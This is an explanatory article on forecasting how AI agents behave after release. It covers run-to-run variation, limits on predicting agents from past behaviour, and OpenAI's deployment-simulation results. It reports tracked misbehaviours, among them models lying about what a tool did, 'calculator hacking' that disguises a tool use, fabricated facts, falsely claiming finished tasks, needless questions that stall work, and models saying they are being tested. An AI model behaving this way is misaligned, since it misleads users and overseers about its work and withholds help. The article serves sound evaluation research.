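# Predicting how AI agents will behave in deployment, and why tools, other agents and conflicting information make it harder

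## What a forecast of an agent's behaviour says

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it take many steps to carry out a task. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, research questions and buy things. Before releasing an agent, a developer wants to know what it will do with real users, and how often. A forecast is a prediction of this behaviour, made before release and precise enough to check afterwards. For example, "In its first month the agent will grant forbidden refunds in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 conversations" is a forecast because it could turn out to be false, whereas "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is too vague to check.

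Most forecasts start from tests. A model's development conditions are the inputs, tools and settings under which its developer trained and tested it. Deployment is the use of the released agent with real users, data and consequences, and its conditions can differ a good deal from those in development. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, explains that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance.

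### From model to agent

The model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or pay anyone. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. This is the program that supplies the model's instructions, memory and tools. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes it as the part that determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues.

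A run goes like this. The scaffold puts together an opening text: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a tool call, which is a structured request that makes software do something, such as run code or issue a refund, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and continues. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the record of a run with n steps as

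C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Gₙ ⊕ Rₙ

where C₁ is the opening text, each G is what the model generates at a step, each R is what the tools return, and ⊕ means "followed by". Everything to the left of a given G can influence it. A wrong guess at step 2 is still part of the input at step 40, unless the scaffold shortens or summarises the record, as many commercial ones do.

A forecast about an agent concerns the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states this explicitly for tests, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, also include the agent's surroundings. An experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka provides some evidence. They had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, then swapped in a larger model. The gain from the larger model was more than twice as large with one scaffold as with the other two,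 but this difference was no longer distinguishable from noise when they scored the same programs on flights from a later year.

A forecast should also specify whether it predicts what the agent will write or what its actions will achieve. In Anthropic's example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### Why two runs differ

The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software selects one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always selects the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a company quoted in Willison (2025), this happens because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, which slightly changes the results of the computation.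 When two tokens are almost equally probable, a slight change can affect which one is selected.

An agent's results can vary noticeably when the same tasks are repeated. Bjarnason and colleagues gave agents 500 real software faults to repair and ran every configuration ten times, for about 60,000 runs in all. The share of faults repaired varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was counted, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The agent searched a single file in the first run and failed to repair the fault, but in the second it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

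Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation between runs to grow with task length. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, found it highest on tasks that spanned several applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one of these tasks, handling a staff grievance, three times and got very different scores, one of which was zero. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) identifies ambiguous task wording, tool errors and delays in outside services as sources of variation besides the model itself.

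A single run is poor evidence about an agent. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated their flight task 52 times with each of six pairings of model and scaffold, results varied more between runs of the same pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. Forecasters can mostly hope to predict only a rate, such as the share of conversations, turns or tasks in which a defined behaviour occurs.

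### Direction, rate, single outcome, worst case

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer its customers, and tests it first to predict how it will behave. Company policy forbids refunds more than 30 days after delivery. In the tests, the model has no tools and can only chat, and an employee makes any payment. The model agrees to a forbidden refund in 10 of 10,000 test conversations, a rate of 0.1%.

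The least demanding forecast is of direction, meaning whether wrong refunds will become more or less common than with the previous model. To make it, the shop needs to run both models through the same conversations and grade them in the same way. A grader that misses a third of the cases will miss about the same share for both models, so the comparison still holds. If the old model had 25 wrong refunds, the new one is probably better, but if it had 12, chance could easily explain the difference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, treats direction as the simplest question for a release decision. A forecast of direction helps the shop choose between two models, but not decide whether either is good enough.

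To decide whether people should check its agent's refunds, the shop needs to know how often the agent gives a wrong one. With a million conversations a year, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand wrong refunds, which the shop can weigh against the cost of checking. To estimate that rate, the test conversations must contain each kind of case in roughly the same proportion as real ones, so a collection of hard cases won't do. One way to get the proportions right is deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with a new model before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes it as part of the company's safety review. Sample size also matters, since a count of 10 in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000.

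Williams and colleagues score a forecast by its factor error, the larger of p/r and r/p, where p is the forecast rate and r is the actual rate. If the shop forecasts 10 per 10,000, the factor error is 2 whether the actual rate in deployment is 20 or 5 per 10,000. The researchers use a ratio because being off by a large factor changes how much harm to expect, even though the absolute difference between two rare-event rates is always small.

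The overall rate barely helps to predict a single outcome, such as whether the model will grant a refund to a furious customer who is two days late. A forecaster who answers "no" every time will be right in 9,990 of the 10,000 conversations but will miss all ten in which the shop loses money. Predicting individual cases requires knowing which features go with failure, and preferably running the same case several times, since each task has its own success rate. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that software engineering has traditionally predicted aggregates such as average error, and contrasts this with an illustration of six systems that succeed and fail in different combinations of winding and foggy conditions. A system that fails only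 in fog may have the same average error as one that fails anywhere, but its user can tell from the weather when it might fail. The shop would use a forecast of this kind to decide which conversations go to a human.

A forecast can also cover the worst case. For example, some wording might get the model to approve a refund every time, and a customer might find it and post it online. Ordinary sampling is weak evidence about such failures. Williams and colleagues give the case of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would miss about nine times in ten. Testers can also search for failures deliberately. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a single success establishes a lower bound on what the system can do. Ten thousand conversations without a failure do not establish an upper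 bound. Anthropic researchers have tried extrapolation and found that the risk of the riskiest queries follows a power law as the number of queries grows, so a small test gives some indication of what a much larger number will contain. Worst-case forecasts help in setting limits, such as a cap on refunds or a decision not to let the model pay them at all.

Each of these forecasts depends on someone having defined the behaviour. Refusing a request is also a behaviour, and a model that refused every refund, including legitimate ones, would have a perfect record on the shop's test. Williams and colleagues therefore first check after release for kinds of misbehaviour missing from their list, and then check direction and rate.

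### Grading the forecaster

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which Alan Chan wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2024, proposes grading people on how well they predict a model's behaviour, in addition to the usual tests of the model itself. Chan worried that developers might have plenty of test results without knowing what those results implied for other circumstances.

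In a "prediction evaluation", a developer receives the results of an initial set of tests and a description of a second set, which it may not run. The second set should differ from the first in ways that deployment might, such as having more varied inputs, different tools or even different tasks. The developer predicts the results of the second set, someone runs the tests, and a judge scores the predictions. In Chan's main example, a regulator asks a developer whether its model will succeed on each test. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer does not understand how the model's behaviour generalises, and the regulator might then demand more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

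The 50% mark only works if successes and failures are about equally common. Always predicting "no" for the shop's wrong refunds scores 99.9%. Chan's other suggested standard handles this better. It compares the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Chan also raises some doubts about the scheme. Running more tests may be simpler. Forecasters may all be so bad that grading them individually is pointless. A regulator that punishes underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risk.

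A more basic objection predates Chan's proposal. Chan credits the idea in part to a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, which discusses "prediction-based evaluation". Hubinger is sceptical that skill at predicting behaviour on testable tasks would carry over to the cases people fear most and cannot test. One might also predict well by training a similar model and watching what it does, without gaining any understanding. The objection seems right about rare and extreme behaviour. It has less force for a shop that wants to know its refund rate, because the shop needs only that the forecast holds and can check it within weeks. Williams and colleagues cite Chan for the idea that predicting behaviour before deployment is a natural benchmark of understanding.

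### How near is near?

Forecasts of an agent's behaviour are most accurate when deployment conditions are similar to those in development. Similarity is a matter of degree, and a deployment can closely match the tests in one respect and differ greatly in another.

| Dimension | The shop's tests | A small step away | A large step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of requests | Ordinary enquiries, some about refunds | More late returns after Christmas | Customers copying wordings that have extracted refunds |
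| Tools | None | Looking up orders | Paying refunds |
| Other parties | One customer | A customer and a supervisor | Another agent, perhaps with opposed aims |
| Consistency of information | One clear policy | A policy with an ambiguous clause | Two policies that contradict each other |
| Length of task | A few messages | A long conversation | A case that runs for days |

Any difference between the situations an agent met in testing and those it meets later is a distribution shift. Even the smallest kind can make a forecast wrong. Suppose 500 of the shop's 10,000 test customers asked for a forbidden refund, and the model granted it to 10 of them, or 2%. In January, 1,000 of every 10,000 customers ask. The model still grants 2% of these requests, but the rate per 10,000 conversations is now 20, so the forecast has a factor error of 2 even though the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues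 therefore treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and warn against using them as evidence about a model that has gained substantially new abilities to act.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a scheme for explaining harm after the event, which also works beforehand as a checklist for finding out what has changed. It separates what stays the same wherever an agent runs, such as its training, from three factors that depend on context. *Task definition* covers unclear requests, tight budgets of time or money, and tasks that clash with other goals. *Tools* may be unavailable, broken, insecure or more powerful than the job requires. *Information* may be out of reach, misleading, or planted by an attacker. In one of the paper's examples, which could also arise at the shop, a support agent usually consults a customer's order history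 but gives generic advice whenever a limit on the number of look-ups blocks its access. A test with unlimited look-ups would not reveal this fallback.

The mix of requests and the length of the task belong mainly under task definition, and the consistency of information under information. Other agents have no heading of their own. Their messages reach the model as information, but agents, unlike documents, can react to what the model does, which is a good reason to list them separately. Tests also differ from deployment because they are tests, which matters if the model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell, or says it believes, that someone is testing it.

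The shop plans to give the model a tool that pays refunds, then add a second agent to share the work. Its policy documents, which several departments maintain, have also begun to contradict each other. This is a conflict, meaning that two or more instructions or pieces of information cannot all be followed or all be true. The shop could test each change separately and add up the effects. Suppose it starts with 10 wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations, the tool alone adds 5, and the contradictory documents alone add another 5. The shop would then expect 20 with both in place. If it found 60 instead, the extra 40 would be an interaction effect, the part of a change in behaviour that appears only when two or more conditions are present together. Testing one change at a time would not have shown it.

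## What past behaviour can prove about new conditions

Before testing each change, the shop might ask how much it can learn from the records it already has. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out what unlimited, error-free records would prove about an agent's choices under conditions it has not met. Such records would often prove nothing about those choices, even if the agent were competent and consistent.

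This result is about guarantees, which have to hold for every possible inner working of the agent that fits the records. A statistical forecast, such as the shop's estimate of its refund rate, describes only what is likely, so it can be wrong in some cases and still be useful.

### What the theorem assumes

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent's choices fit a world model, a representation of how its actions and other things affect one another, whether or not the agent physically contains one. They also assume that this model gives the true results of every available action where the agent trained, and they call such an agent grounded. Finally, they assume that the agent always picks the action with the best average result in its world model. An observer can see the agent's situations, actions and results, including a score from 0 to 1 that the agent tries to maximise, but cannot see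 the world model.

Mathematically, the world model is a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables, each with a rule for computing it from other variables and from hidden factors. Replacing one variable's rule with a fixed value, while leaving the other rules alone, represents a change made from outside, such as a drug that sets a patient's blood pressure.

Theory gives some support for assuming that an agent has a world model. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proved that any agent able to generalise to goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned one. It is more doubtful that the world model is correct throughout training. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no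 realistic agent knows its whole environment, and that one should certify only the parts needed for a given task. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and adds that an agent need not distinguish between states if its goals never depended on the difference.

### One record, two possible choices

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Blood pressure is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which differ in hidden ways, and the agent has learned exactly how often each treatment works. The hospital now wants to use the agent for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table shows two world models that the agent might have.

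| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | What works at pressure 1, in world model 1 | What works at pressure 1, in world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60% under both world models. When blood pressure is fixed at 1, A works for 20% and B for 80% under world model 1, so an agent with that model picks B. Under world model 2, A works for 80% and B for 40%, so the agent picks A. More observation in the original hospital would not show which treatment the agent would pick when blood pressure is fixed, because both world models fit everything that happens there.

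The two world models must match for patients of kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Nobody has seen the other three kinds at that pressure, so a world model can contain anything about them. They may not respond to treatment like kinds 1 and 4, because whatever gave them a different blood pressure may also change how they respond.

### How common the condition must have been

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable under a new condition if an observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better in every world model that fits the records. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all actions but one. With only two actions, the definitions are equivalent.

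To rule out an action, the observer has to compare the worst case for an alternative with the best case for the action itself. Let z be the new condition, P(z) the share of training cases in which it already occurred, and μ the average score of an action in those cases. If someone now imposes z everywhere, the average score of the action is at least μP(z), which is what it would be if the action scored 0 in every case where z is new. It is at most μP(z) + 1 − P(z), which is what it would be if the action scored 1 in all of them. Theorem 1, in the case where the agent has no further information about the situation, says that an observer can rule out action d* if and only if some other action d satisfies

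μ(d)P(z) − [μ(d*)P(z) + 1 − P(z)] > 0

Here P(z) is the same for both actions. (In general it can differ, since an action may affect how often z occurs.) The condition rearranges to

P(z) × [μ(d) − μ(d*)] > 1 − P(z)

The left side is the known advantage of d, weighted by how often anyone could observe it. The right side is the share of cases in which z is new, and that share determines the uncertainty.

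Suppose the shop's agent looks up each order before deciding what to do. The look-up often failed in training, but after an upgrade it will always work. In the training cases where it worked, passing the customer to an employee scored 0.9 on average and refusing scored 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The cases where it failed may have involved unusual orders, so the observer cannot tell from the records what would be best for those customers once the look-up works. With a difference of 0.6 between the two averages, the observer can rule out refusing only if P(z), the share of training cases where the look-up worked, exceeds 1/1.6, or 0.625. If the look-up worked 70% of the time, passing the customer on will score at least 0.63 on average after the upgrade and refusing at most 0.51, so the observer can rule out refusing. At 60%, the figures are 0.54 and 0.58, so the observer cannot.

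This standard is hard to meet because P(z) would have to exceed one half even if one action always succeeded and the other always failed. The medical example doesn't meet it, since only 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. If the condition never occurred in training, P(z) is 0 and the records rule out nothing. The shop's chat-only tests therefore rule out nothing about behaviour with a tool that pays refunds.

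Records from several environments narrow the range of possible world models, and the researchers prove a version of the theorem for that case. The problem disappears if the observer can impose the new condition in one of those environments, which is a good reason to test under the new condition even when there are plenty of records from the old one.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Few real agents have a perfect world model, and the observer may not know exactly what will change. Bellot and colleagues therefore rework the medical example under weaker assumptions. They calculate the preference gap, which is one treatment's score in the agent's world model minus the other's. The table gives the lowest gap that each set of assumptions guarantees. The observer can rule out a treatment only if this number is above 0.

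| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap, B minus A | Lowest gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, world model correct in training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| World model's probabilities slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the observed score at least 90% of the time when that score is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
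| Cause of the change unknown, but 90% of new patients have a blood pressure of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The last row follows from a theorem that applies to every agent and every record. If the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, an observer cannot rule out any action. Knowing how common each kind of input is in the new environment helps somewhat, which suggests the shop should at least find out what its January customers will ask for.

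If an agent reliably prefers one action to another only when the difference exceeds some threshold, the gap has to exceed that threshold instead of 0. With a threshold of 0.1, the shop's look-up would need to have worked in about 69% of training cases.

Knowledge of causes, by contrast, can make the agent easier to predict. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and the results of treatment, and the agent's world model reflected this, patients whose blood pressure was changed to 1 would respond like those already at 1. Treatment B would then work for all of them and treatment A for half, so the observer could predict that the agent would choose B. The paper shows that a weaker assumption of this kind also tightens the bounds.

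### What behaviour shows about fairness and harm

An observer may also want to know whether the agent considers its own decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues use a definition of fairness that asks what would have happened if a person had belonged to a different group. For a decision about a woman, the fairness gap is the score that the agent's world model gives the same decision had she been a man, minus the score it gives the actual case. If the decision scores 0.7 on average for women, the gap can lie anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and always contains 0, so an observer can never establish from the records that the agent considers its decision unfair, or even nearly fair. An observer can still measure whether women actually get worse results than men. The paper also shows that behaviour does narrow the possibilities under another definition of fairness, which compares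 the groups while holding all other facts fixed.

The paper's introduction treats harm in the same way as fairness, but the theorem on harm gives a less pessimistic result. Under the paper's definition, giving B harms a patient if B fails and A would have worked. If we know only that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, the share harmed by B in the agent's world model could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. More generally, if the success rates of A and B are a and b, the share lies between max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b). The theorem's formula gives the same range in this example but seems to contain an error, since it implies that everyone is harmed when both treatments always work.

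### Forecasting without a guarantee

The theorem gives equal weight to every world model that fits the records, however contrived. In world model 1, for example, changing a patient's blood pressure makes B stop working for one kind of patient and start working for two others. A doctor might find that implausible and give the model less weight. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "not probabilistic in nature" and call this a possible limitation.

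A forecaster can instead start from a prior, an assumption about which causal models are more likely, and compute a probable range. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a neural network to do this for causal questions in general. The weak point is the prior, because when two causal models fit the old records equally well, more of the same records won't change their relative odds. The forecast then depends on what the forecaster assumed at the start.

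Statistical forecasts can nevertheless work well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and guessing the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, calling for probabilities, decisions or bets. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, this explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation, even when they tested the method on an area and a decision framing they had not used to fit it. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

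The experiment was easier than forecasting a deployment, because the researchers saw some of a model's answers about a case before predicting the rest, and each answer was a single decision rather than a step in a long task. Still, it supplies evidence from what models say about themselves, which Bellot and colleagues leave out of their theorem because an agent's words may not match its actions. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together.

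### Agents that do not maximise

Language models do not consistently pursue what they seem to prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices that were not used to produce them. The models were then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and were told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models directly to make an effort improved their work. An observer who had inferred the models' goals from their choices would have wrongly expected them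 to write better for the outcomes they ranked highly.

The theorem is still relevant to agents that don't always maximise. Its few guarantees depend on the assumption that the agent maximises, so an agent that doesn't may take an action that an observer has "ruled out". Other departures from maximising make prediction easier. For example, an agent that has learned never to grant a late refund, whatever the expected benefit, is more predictable than the theorem implies. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that strict maximisation is too demanding a test of whether beliefs guide actions, and uses a looser test that allows for random variation in choices and so suits statistical forecasts better than guarantees.

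The theorem's causal models also exclude feedback, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. This seriously limits the theorem's use for agents that react to the results of their own tool calls or to other agents.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a related result that does not depend on goals or world models. It considers a model that behaves differently under a condition that is rare in testing but common in deployment. Suppose the condition occurs in 1 of 100,000 test conversations and 1 of 10 real ones. A test of 10,000 conversations will probably miss it. Suppose also that the model is equally likely to be always safe or to fail whenever the condition occurs. Any estimate of its failure rate in deployment based on this test will then be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. Even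 a statistical forecast fails here, because the tests contain almost no information about how the model behaves under the condition.

### Looking inside

Bellot and colleagues assume an observer who sees only behaviour. A developer can also examine the model's internal computations, which may differ between two models that behave identically in tests. Srivastava shows that an evaluator with a sufficiently accurate detector for the hidden condition can estimate the risk, although that evaluator may also use inputs from deployment, which would help even without the detector.

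In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, or accept it only if the brackets are also properly nested. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string. When tested on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested, some networks accepted nearly all of them and others rejected nearly all. A small third group judged by the first bracket alone.

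The researchers then looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a transformer gives to each position in its input. Networks whose attention singled out misplaced brackets in familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. This attention pattern helped predict the behaviour but did not always cause it. When Li and colleagues disabled attention patterns of one type, the networks followed the nesting rule more closely.

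These tasks are far simpler than answering customers, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to look for. They could also learn what the internal signs meant from hundreds of comparable networks, whereas a company usually has one model to release. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says it is possible to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals, but that detecting such failures is a significant challenge for current methods.

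## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur in familiar use

A model's behaviour is easiest to forecast when it will do the same job as its predecessor for the same users, because the developer already has a record of what those users ask. Deployment simulation uses that record. Williams and colleagues tested it on ChatGPT and found that it was good at predicting whether a behaviour was about to become much more or much less common. Across all the behaviours they tracked, however, its forecasts of the rate were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

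### How deployment simulation works

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations between users and the current model, and deletes everything after each chosen message, including the current model's answer. The new model reads the remaining conversation and writes its own answer, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.

The developer then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking and adds any important ones to the list of tracked behaviours. Williams and colleagues use an automated audit for this search. For each behaviour on the list, the developer settles on a grader, which is another language model with written instructions for recognising that behaviour. The share of answers the grader flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. After release, the developer runs the same graders on a sample of the new model's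 real answers and compares the rates.

The comparison works only if the measurement method stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report issued with that model, included forecasts for the company's next model. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explained that the company could not fairly check those forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much.

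### The test on ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from its coding agent and from other companies' software. The results therefore describe ordinary chat, in which the model sometimes uses a tool such as a web browser.

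The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For all nine, the grader could read the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the model was in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so they show only what the method would have predicted.

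### Direction

OpenAI's usual evidence about forbidden content comes from a set of hard prompts, which are real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one, the natural forecast is that it will misbehave more often in use. The set covers nine kinds of forbidden content, so the three model changes give 27 forecasts of whether misbehaviour will rise or fall.

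In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). When the researchers included the dishonest behaviours, for which there are no hard prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size. Its advantage is smaller when all 27 cases are counted, including those with small changes. The simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

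Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which counted as a miss, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the hard prompts score 7 of 10 and the other method scores 9 of 10, which is too few cases to show that one method is better. The ties still reveal a weakness, because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is worse.

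Results on hard prompts can also change in the opposite direction from the real rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate of such answers fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Perhaps the newer model was worse at the hardest requests but better at ordinary ones, which are far more common.

### Rates, and the forecast that nothing will change

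Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median factor error of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2 and 19 were within a factor of 5. Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others, and any forecast that gets this roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

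This "no change" forecast takes almost no work to make, and it was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, it had the same median error as the simulation, about 1.5. Fewer of its predictions were within a factor of 2 (13 of 20), but its worst error was below 6, compared with 21 for the simulation.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal comparison between the two. If the grader flags K of N real answers and the forecast rate is p, the score for that behaviour is

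−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better and means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation had a better score than the "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence that it was the better forecaster (p = 0.66). An earlier analysis was more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20), but it contained a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made "no change" look worse than it was. The researchers found the error themselves and reported both results.

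Williams and colleagues also converted the hard-prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each kind of content to data from three earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these estimates in 6 of 9 cases (p = 0.047). They do not treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct a mistake in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Eleven behaviours became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer than a forecast of "no change" for 8 of them. It was closer for only 3 of the 9 that moved less. The paper presents this as evidence that the simulation did best where forecasts matter most. But this groups the behaviours by how much they changed, which nobody knows before release, and "no change" is bound to do badly on those that changed a lot.

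Before release, a forecaster can see where the simulated rate differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours. The table gives the rates that Williams and colleagues published for these behaviours, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Factor error of simulation | Factor error of "no change" |
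|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Stating that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
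| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of "no change" in four of the eight cases, and less close in the other four. Some of its successes are impressive, especially the forecast that lying about tools would triple. But a developer who saw only the first two columns of numbers could not have told which forecasts to believe.

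### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. This is some evidence that the audit works, though it comes from only one fairly common behaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

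The forecast of this problem's rate for GPT-5.4 was the worst in the study. It implied that the problem would almost disappear, but the rate tripled.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release. Write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers messages taken from conversations with model Y. The forecast came from 5.4 → 5.2. Once GPT-5.4 had real users, the researchers could also run 5.4 → 5.4, in which the model answers messages from its own conversations. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

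forecast / actual = [(5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4)] × [(5.4 → 5.4) / actual]

The first bracket measures the effect of a change in what users say, because only the conversations differ and the model and test environment stay the same. The second measures the effect of the test environment, meaning the software and tools around the model, because the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. The two effects can offset each other. If one halves the forecast and the other doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

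The test environment caused most of the large errors. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers through different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem because a web search may return different results a month later. OpenAI has had some success with a second model that imitates the tools' responses. The change in conversations probably mattered less, since the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations were less than two months apart.

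A developer can check the test environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing how often each behaviour occurs with its known rate in real use. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was 1.2 for forbidden content, and most of that could have been chance. For dishonest and similar behaviour, the median was 1.5 and several of the gaps were too large to be chance, so the fix left some of the problem in place.

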